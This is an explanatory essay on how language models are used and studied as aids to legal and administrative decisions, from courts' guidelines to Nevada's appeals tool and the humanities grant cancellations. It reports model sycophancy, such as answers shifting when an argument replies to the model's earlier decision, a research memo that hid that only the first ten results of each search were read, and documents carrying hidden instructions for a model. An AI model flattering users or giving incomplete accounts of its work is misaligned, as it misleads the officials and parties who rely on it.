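In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare language models to a judge whom Virginia's Supreme Court removed for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. They selected 500 US appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win in each case, using settings meant to minimise randomness.

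A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. On a subset of 50 questions, o1 was unstable on 14, although its settings allowed more randomness.

GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many of their unstable questions, so the 43% figure for GPT-4o doesn't mean that it decided that share of cases by coin toss. If a model gives one answer 19 times out of 20, two people with identical cases would get different results 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If it splits 14 to 6, they would get different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

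A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from a model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time, so the losing side would have trouble spotting the inconsistency. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can't be sure why this happens. One possibility is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculations in a different order, which has nothing to do with the merits of a case.

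The models agreed with the real courts 46–54% of the time, which is close to chance. This is weak evidence of inaccuracy, because the judges who heard these cases had disagreed. The changes in the models' answers when they were asked the same question 20 times are stronger evidence of a problem, although the judges were not tested this way. This instability may depend on how hard the question is, since GPT-5 gave the same answer every time within each version of the car-accident case.

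According to Posner and Saran's summary, Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models are also highly sensitive to how a prompt is phrased and often disagree with one another. To address the concern about phrasing, Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still chose the designated law every time. This is reassuring about this case, but they tested only one rewording of a question that GPT-5 had already answered perfectly.

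Other critics question whether models should interpret legal language at all. Waldon and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that models are poorly suited to this because their training data don't reflect natural, ordinary language. Like Choi, they found that small changes in wording often produced very different answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which also studies ordinary meaning, points out that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions concern who should win a whole case, so they don't directly test interpretation. It also notes that a study reporting near-expert explanations of legal terms didn't check whether that result held under different prompts.

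In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein identify two problems with using a language model as an interpreter. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input can change its answer, often enough to change who wins. Fixing this instability would leave the second problem, which is that a reliable answer may not measure the right thing. A large survey of people who buy breakfast cereal could give a stable estimate of the sun's temperature, but it would only measure what those people believe. Likewise, a model may always define "vehicle" the same way, but its definition may not match how people use the word.

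### Two advocates and a model as judge

People's right to be heard before an official decides against them is worth little if nothing they say could change the decision, but a judge who always sides with the better speaker isn't deciding on the merits. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested where models fall between these extremes.

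They used 15 cases that had divided appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote short arguments for both sides. Models in 20 different set-ups then acted as judges, each choosing between arguments by two different advocates. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge that paid no attention to the quality of the arguments should pick each advocate about half the time. For any pair of advocates, A and B:

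persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, the distance between A's 75% and an even split. The highest possible score is 0.5. Average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and every set-up was persuadable to a statistically significant degree.

The table gives results for six of the set-ups. The first column of figures shows how often the stronger advocate won in the most lopsided pairing. The next shows how often the result changed when the two sides swapped places in the prompt. For the last column, a model decided a case without any arguments, then decided it again after reading an argument for the side it had rejected.

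| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed with the order | Answer changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Gemini's last two figures come from the later Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

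GPT-5 nano seems to be easy to persuade but bad at telling which of two arguments is stronger. More than half of its results depended on the order of the arguments, and a one-sided argument usually changed its answer, even though the first column alone makes it look like the hardest model to sway. Gemini and GPT-5.1 kept their answers much more often when they read only the opposing argument, which suggests that they relied more on their own assessment of the case.

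Order affected even the best models' decisions, although it has no legal significance. When they decided without any arguments, the models in the first three rows gave their usual answer 92–97% of the time, so random variation is unlikely to explain all the change. Five of the cases came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, which makes this study the closest thing to a retest of their work on newer models, although the two studies measure consistency differently.

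Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time when the opposing argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision, compared with 11% when it saw the argument without that decision. Suttle and Lillis blame sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. In a benefits office, a claimant who argued back in a chat could do much better than one who made the same argument in the original application.

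A stronger advocate may win because it found a better legal point, so its win isn't necessarily a fault in the judging. To test whether legal content affected the outcome, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case and had them argue against the same model without it. The better-informed advocate won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so legal content seems to matter. But the model judges may also have responded to something else. They rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

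Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges on the same arguments, and good lawyers presumably win more often in real courts too. They think how much influence an advocate should have is a political question, partly because it affects how the justice system treats people who can't argue their case well.

In a study of newer models, a statement from the defendant often made little difference to the verdict. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, play jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented criminal cases. Adding an emotional statement from the defendant left 68–86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, it made the verdict harsher in 13.7% of cases and milder in 7.9%. Wu notes that human jurors also tend to make up their minds early and may distrust emotional appeals.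 An unchanged verdict could mean that the model failed to take new information into account, or only that the statement added nothing to the evidence.

### Whether to break a contract

Some legal questions depend on values as well as rules. Suppose a company has promised to sell its goods to one customer, and a second customer offers so much that the company could break the contract, compensate the first customer in full and still make more money. Some legal thinkers regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying, so they see nothing wrong with breaking it. Others think a promise creates a moral duty, and money doesn't fully make up for breaking it.

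Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with Matthew Krzus that collected 158,388 recommendations from five AI systems on whether to break a contract. When the researchers didn't assign a professional role, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated that breaking the contract would start to pay at about $2,001. Because they agreed on the arithmetic, Rizner suggests that they may have been following different norms.

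Small changes to the situation also affected the advice. On average, the models recommended breaking the contract 8.9 percentage points more often when it set a price for doing so. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect in people. When the researchers told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 points more often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21.0 points less often.

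These recommendations were advice that a client could still reject, and they came from 2025 models, so newer versions may answer differently. But the experiment shows that tests of accuracy and consistency can miss a problem. GPT-5 got the arithmetic right and gave the same recommendation every time, yet someone who thinks promises should bind would still call its advice wrong. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use, and that parties who expect to rely on AI consider naming a "model of record" in advance. If a benefits office changed models without similar precautions, it could start deciding borderline claims differently even though nobody had changed its policy.

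## Where have courts and government agencies used or proposed language models for decisions?

Courts and government agencies have used language models for tasks ranging from defining a word, which leaves the official almost all of the deciding, to writing a finished ruling, which may leave the official little to do except sign it. Several other uses fall between these two.

### Looking up a word

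The best-known use of a language model by a judge did not affect who won the case. James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline over a pit, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child's injury led to a claim against him, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* for a different reason. Snell had denied in his application for the policy that he did any work on recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the contract.

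Judge Kevin Newsom described in a separate opinion how he had spent hours trying to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Dictionaries gave him no clear test. Requiring plants or other natural features would exclude garden lights, and requiring an improvement in how a yard looks would exclude regrading the ground to keep water out of a basement. In photographs, the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer covered changes to land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", including paths and fences, which matched Newsom's sense of how people use the word. They also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT said yes, while Google's Bard was less definite.

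Newsom argues that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, so they should be good at predicting how ordinary people use a word. Judges can also publish their questions and the model's answers, as he did, whereas they rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He concedes that models invent facts and that their training data may underrepresent people who seldom write online. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only the sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a stocking cap.

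In hindsight, Newsom thought the first question, which asked for a definition, was the right one to ask. A judge can apply a definition to the facts. Asking whether a trampoline is landscaping also asks the model to apply the definition, and a judge who simply adopted the answer would let the model decide the dispute. Newsom wrote that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically. At a later panel, reported by Harvard Law School, he said that putting a case's final question to ChatGPT had an "ick factor".

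*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects even to asking models what words ordinarily mean. Pretraining exposes a model to a lot of ordinary language, but later training pushes its answers towards examples written by a small number of researchers, paid data workers and other models. ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" apparently comes from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. Companies can also change answers deliberately. Someone at xAI instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and the company reversed the change after outsiders discovered it. Defenders of Newsom's idea compare a model to a law clerk. Curl and colleagues reply that judges choose their own clerks and would object if those clerks took instructions from OpenAI.

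They give no example of a company distorting the meaning of a legal term in its own favour, so that danger remains hypothetical. Accidental distortion is easier to test. The Harvard panel discussed work by Carissa Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to commercial models and found that an irrelevant remark about the colour red could affect whether a model called a tomato a vegetable. By contrast, Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, mention an experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting the consensus meaning of a phrase.

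Judges have also disagreed about asking models what people commonly know. Curl and colleagues summarise the three opinions in *Ross v. United States*, a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case. The majority rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. A concurring judge was open to courts using such tools once they had dealt with security and privacy, and the dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answers to support his position.

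### Summarising the file

A model has more influence when it summarises a document than when it defines a term, because the summary can determine which facts an official sees. The UK Home Office tested this use in asylum cases, where a caseworker decides whether someone would be in danger if sent home. One tool summarised the transcript of the applicant's interview and another searched the department's information about conditions in other countries, but caseworkers still made the decisions.

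The Home Office's evaluation, published in April 2025, found that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. The department removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. These figures don't show whether caseworkers would have reached the same decisions after reading the full transcripts. This matters because an asylum decision can depend on a small detail, such as whether a date in the interview matches one in an earlier statement, and a caseworker who reads a summary without the date has no reason to look for it.

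In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute over whether one side should hand over certain papers. This was a safer case for AI summaries because both sides had argued in writing and he didn't have to decide whether any witness was telling the truth. He said that he had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research, and had made the decision himself.

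Checking a summary against its sources will expose invented quotations but may not reveal omissions. Ho and Martin asked the model Claude Fable 5 whether a US agency had properly answered public objections when it withdrew a set of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model searched the 88,800 comments the agency had received, downloaded more than 500,000 words and wrote a memorandum with quotations and precise citations. Ho and Martin discovered only by inspecting its tool calls that it had retrieved just the first ten results of each search. A judge working from the memorandum alone could have confirmed every citation and still missed an objection that only one group had raised.

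### Drafting the reasons

In January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapy. He ruled for the child and included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in his judgment. One of the questions was whether autistic children are exempt from such fees, which was close to what he had to decide.

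In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that Padilla had not violated the parties' right to a fair process, because he had reached his decision on legal grounds before he consulted ChatGPT. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning and that judges who use it should be open about this and check the results. The court told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidance, and that body did so in December. The order of events matters because a judge who has already decided is less likely to adopt a model's view. However, the order is hard for a losing party to verify, because a judgment that quotes ChatGPT looks much the same whether the judge consulted it before or after deciding.

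Curl and colleagues report that judges at one Chinese court have used language models to generate full opinions in civil and commercial cases. The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen introduced such a system in 2024. Under a 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however far the technology advances. Its output is for reference only, and the judge who decides the case is responsible for the result.

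This rule makes clear who must answer for a judgment, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge has worked through the reasons, particularly when the judge receives a complete, fluent draft before writing anything. The most useful evidence would be how often judges reject a draft's result or rewrite its reasoning, compared with cases they draft themselves.

Courts' use of AI for drafting has already led to errors. Curl and colleagues mention a Brazilian decision, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited nonexistent precedents. According to Ho and Martin, two US federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the courts had granted them. Anyone can detect an invented case by looking it up, but it would be much harder to detect that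 a draft citing real cases gives too little weight to one side's best argument.

### What courts allow their judges to do

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that didn't exist, raising suspicion that generative AI had helped write it. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the episode made the province's courts more anxious to agree on rules. Their four chief judges signed common guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on August 31 and announced them in September.

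The guidelines are recommendations and apply to every level of court in the province, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal.

| Judges may consider generative AI for | Judges should not use it for |
|---|---|
| Correcting, rephrasing or translating their own text, except draft judgments | Substantive legal reasoning |
| Administrative tasks unconnected with judicial reasoning | Analysing facts or assessing evidence and credibility |
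| A chronology of facts the judge has already identified | Determining the outcome of a case |
| A strictly descriptive summary of testimony or a document | Writing any of the reasons for a decision |
| Finding information in a specified document | Finding outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties haven't been able to address |

Even for the tasks on the left, judges must check the output against the original source and keep confidential material out of the tool. They should also examine documents from the parties before entering them into the tool, because a document can contain hidden instructions meant to influence the model. If in doubt, they should not use AI.

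Quebec's courts reason that generative AI has neither judgement nor conscience, can't be held accountable, and can't understand the human, social and legal context of a case. Its workings are also largely opaque, which the courts consider reason enough for caution, and no court yet has an approved and secure tool. In the courts' press release accompanying the guidelines, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges add that AI could not take over even part of judging.

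The last two reasons may weaken as researchers learn more about how models work and courts acquire better tools. The claim about context is partly a prediction about competence, which experiments could contradict. The point about accountability, however, would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake.

The rule on summaries is probably the hardest to follow. Under the guidelines, AI may help to report what someone said or wrote and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant or credible. Every summary leaves something out, though, and choosing what to omit usually requires some view of what matters. Checking the summary against the original would help, but according to the guidelines, it can also use up the time saved. An optional questionnaire attached to the guidelines offers another protection. It includes a question about whether judges formed their own analysis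 before consulting the tool, an order that also mattered to Colombia's Constitutional Court.

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) barred AI assistants in a pilot project from drafting judgments, interpreting texts, summarising long documents or giving legal opinions. The court configured the assistants to decline such requests. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges used nine assistants, each with a narrow job such as translation or finding a provision in the Civil Code.

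The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) covers 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant. On a set of 90 test questions, the writing and translation tools scored between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10 and the legal research tools between 7.8 and 9.0. The citation tool made something up at least once. Partway through the project, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test them all again before continuing. A tool may therefore behave differently after a court has approved it.

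None of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is believable because the tools were used for narrow tasks, but self-reports are weak evidence of influence, as the war-crimes experiment suggested.

The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales is more permissive about summaries. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, along with preparing presentations and emails, but tells judges to make sure the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis, and holds judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Judges there also have Microsoft's Copilot Chat as an approved tool on their official devices, which removes one of the Quebec courts' reasons for caution.

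US federal judges have less guidance. Ho and Martin describe interim guidance that a task force of the courts' administrative office issued in July 2025 but did not publish. It covers the use, purchase and security of AI tools and cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions. Individual judges set rules for their own chambers. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22% used AI weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited it in their chambers and 18% discouraged it, while nearly a quarter had no official policy. Someone who appears before a federal judge may therefore be unable to find out which rules apply.

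Ho and Martin oppose bans because lawyers will use AI anyway, and a judge who has never tried it will struggle to notice what a lawyer's AI tool left out. They propose a secure, court-run system in which judges could compare models, starting with public records. This would help judges learn how models fail without relying on one in a pending case.

### Recommending who should win

Nevada has given a language model a larger part of the decision. People who are refused unemployment benefits there can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The state began working with Google in September 2023, when it had a large backlog of appeals from the pandemic.

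Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the new process. The referee holds the hearing over Zoom, software transcribes it, and the model compares the transcript with the law and earlier cases and recommends a decision. The referee then verifies the findings and the legal provisions. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada planned to use an existing model rather than train a new one. The system would retrieve passages from a database of state unemployment law and past appeals and give them to the model along with the case.

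Nevada's contract for its unemployment appeals tool requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct in nine cases out of ten. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the rollout was late because accuracy had been lower than officials wanted. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to take information from all the documents. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed.

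If exactly 90% of drafts were correct, a thousand appeals would produce 100 wrong ones. How many of those errors reached claimants would depend on how well referees checked the drafts. The 90% figure also depends on state workers' opinion of the right answer, which a court might not share.

The expected time savings are uncertain too. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and human review might add 10 to 30, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool could save a lot of time on a complicated appeal but might slow down a simple one. A referee who reviews a complicated appeal in ten minutes has probably not gone back through all the evidence, although referees who conducted the hearing themselves know what the witnesses said.

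Skip Daly, a state senator, worries about automation bias, that people will check the tool's output less carefully over time. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. The pandemic backlog has subsided, so the state has less reason to hurry than it did at first. The project was to cost $2.6 million in total. In March 2026, officials expected to start using the tool within weeks. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, later said that the state had rolled it out and that applicants couldn't opt out. The accuracy target and the test results don't show how often referees overrule the tool in live appeals.

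The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that runs hearings for parties who want to settle a dispute outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It started with construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, so there are no witnesses whose honesty the system would have to assess. The association developed it with QuantumBlack, part of the consulting firm McKinsey, using more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. A case goes through five steps:

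1. Both parties agree to use the AI arbitrator and submit their claims and documents.
2. The system sorts the material into separate claims and summarises each side's position.
3. The parties review the summary and can correct it if the system has misunderstood them.
4. The system assesses the claims against the evidence and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

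The third step improves on just handing a draft to a reviewer, because the parties know the case better than anyone and have a strong incentive to point out a missing argument before it affects the result. Officials have not described a similar opportunity for claimants in their accounts of the Nevada tool. The parties can't correct the weighing of evidence in the fourth step, so that part still depends on the human arbitrator.

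The association has described savings in time and money, but the most informative result would be how often its human arbitrators change who wins. Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee that it is sound. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that Quebec's Superior Court annulled a human arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on legal authorities that didn't exist, which AI had probably invented.

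### Sorting grants for cancellation

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, to scholars, writers and institutions. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, ran the process. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

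The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the endowment rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

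| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | It would give insight into Jewish thought |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It showed the industry's influence on city officials |
| Digitising books with movable paper flaps | It promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It preserved "underrepresented voices" |

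McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is plausible, since Suttle and Lillis found similar sycophancy in model judges, but nobody appears to have tested it. The wording of the question could explain many of the answers without sycophancy, because most research about people relates to diversity in some way if "at all" is the standard. The plastics answer is harder to explain, since it only described the project and added the tag "#DEI".

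Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and gave the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare any project whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox then sent the cancellation notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

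It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from ChatGPT's answers. The lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so either ChatGPT answered "Yes" for nearly every grant or a "No" did little to protect one. Another official testified that the DOGE staff also targeted grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, and McDonald said the aim was to start with "a clean slate". In some cases, ChatGPT may have provided a justification for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. Two people turned its selections into actual decisions, apparently with little interest in whether the selections were right.

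Grant holders could not see any of this. Their notices cited agency priorities and the president's agenda but didn't mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. ChatGPT's role became known only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it then produced about 3,700 further documents. People who lose a benefit or a grant can seldom afford a lawsuit on this scale.

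In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders. The case is now before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

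### Should a model be the judge?

In all these cases, a person at least formally made the decision. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that a person need not always do so. He imagined a program that could write judicial opinions and proposed testing it by having a panel compare its opinions with those of human judges, without knowing who had written which. If the panel found the program's opinions at least as persuasive, Volokh saw no good reason to reject the program because of how it worked internally. He reasoned that we can't observe a human judge's thinking either, and that we already assess judges largely by the reasons they write down.

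Models may now be close to passing such a test. Ho and Martin report a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. The questions were common hypothetical cases with the facts supplied, and answering them is easier than judging a real dispute. Still, this result would have seemed far off in 2019.

A larger problem is that persuasiveness may be the wrong thing to measure. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models gave contradictory answers about who should win an appeal, a legal expert found no unsound analysis on either side. A model that can write a convincing opinion for both parties would do well on Volokh's test whichever party it chose. A better test could require the program to reach the same result each time and have evaluators read its opinions in many similar cases together. Human judges would have to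 meet the same standard, which some might fail to do.

The philosopher John Tasioulas raises a more basic objection in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023). He argues that, as well as a correct result, courts owe people an explanation that reflects the real grounds of the decision and a decision maker who can answer for it. He also values a kind of reciprocity, in which the person who applies the law is a fellow human being who has to live under it too. A program could write a flawless opinion without providing any of these.

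A supporter of AI judges could reply that an institution can answer for a program's rulings by hearing appeals, correcting errors and paying compensation. That would meet part of the demand for accountability, and it may be more than a claimant gets from an overworked official today. It doesn't supply reciprocity, and it helps with explanation only if the program's stated reasons are the ones that produced its result. People may also value these things differently. A builder who is owed money might gladly give them up for a cheap ruling next month, and the arbitration association's system lets both sides make that choice. Nevada's claimants reportedly can't opt out, so the state can't defend its tool by saying they agreed to it.

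## Does a human signature keep the decision human?

Agencies and courts that use language models usually answer worries about machine decisions by pointing to a person, such as the Nevada referee who approves the draft ruling. On this view, the model only writes a draft, and the person who signs it makes the decision.

A human signature normally does keep the decision human in terms of legal authority, because it turns a draft into an authorised decision. It is weaker evidence of what determined the outcome. The officer who signed determined it if they would have noticed and changed a draft that reached the opposite result from the same file. If they would have signed that draft too, the model's output determined the outcome. Nobody can run this test on a past case, but researchers can approximate it by giving people wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept.

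### Why people sign what they are given

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A caseworker may follow a wrong suggestion, for example by refusing someone who qualifies. They may also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The second error is harder to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Anchoring is a different problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes it as the pull of an initial number on later estimates, even when the number carries no information. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Legal professionals showed the same effect in a German experiment published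 in 2006, in which they rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three.

Automation bias depends on trusting the machine, so a warning that the model makes mistakes might reduce it. Anchoring can happen even when people know the number they were shown is meaningless, which suggests a warning won't be enough. A draft decision may also anchor people more strongly than a number does, because it includes selected facts and an argument.

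Replacing the human reviewer with a second model doesn't necessarily help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, which is mainly about models that grade other models' work, warns that seeing an earlier score compromises the grading model's independence too.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can only be expected to catch a model's errors under certain conditions:

- Enough time to read the file as well as the draft.
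- Independent access to the evidence. A caseworker who sees only the model's summary of an asylum interview can't discover what it left out.
- Competence, both in the subject and in the ways that models go wrong.
- Authority to depart from the draft. The acting chairman's name was on humanities grant cancellations that DOGE staff had chosen.
- No penalty for departing from it. If approval takes one click and disagreement takes a written justification, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve.

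Many policies require a human reviewer without ensuring these conditions. In 2022 the scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He argued that such policies can make matters worse, because they make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. His review came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how people respond to fluent drafts.

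ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical file. Software picked out the claims by comparing diagnoses with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The software was not a language model, but the case shows that a doctor can sign a decision without properly reviewing it.

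A low rate of disagreement with a model doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If the model is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of its drafts. An office has to know which drafts were wrong before it can tell a perfect reviewer from an inattentive one.

### What happens when people check a model

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Training evidently didn't protect them completely. However, the comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. A third group without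 AI would have separated the two effects.

Reviewers may not make better decisions when a model explains more. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested this by asking people to predict someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. They received a recommendation from one AI model and a language model's written analysis of it. Going through the analysis of every feature of the case did not significantly improve their decisions. They did better, and followed fewer wrong recommendations, when an algorithm chose which pieces of analysis to show them. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it also gives the algorithm some influence over the decision.

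Another approach is to make people do more of the thinking. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, the model offered reasoning but left out the answer, and people disproportionately ignored its advice altogether. This removed some over-reliance (following wrong advice) but increased under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

Both errors matter when an office works out whether its reviewers improve on the model. Suppose the model is right in a share *a* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong answers but also spoil a share *s* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is:

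gain from review = *c* × (1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

Take 1,000 cases in which the model gets 900 right. Reviewers who correct 40% of the errors rescue 40 cases. If they also overturn 5% of the right answers, they spoil 45, and the office ends up slightly worse off than with no review. The more accurate the model, the fewer right answers reviewers can afford to spoil. (This counts every error equally. An office may reasonably accept some wrongful grants to prevent a wrongful refusal.)

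*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend. These tools are mostly simple statistical formulas rather than language models. Judges often overrode their recommendations, and the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The review found little evidence about when overrides make decisions better or worse, so judges who act independently of the tools may not make better decisions.

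In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk score and its recommendation. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. But replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate, so the judge was contributing to their accuracy.

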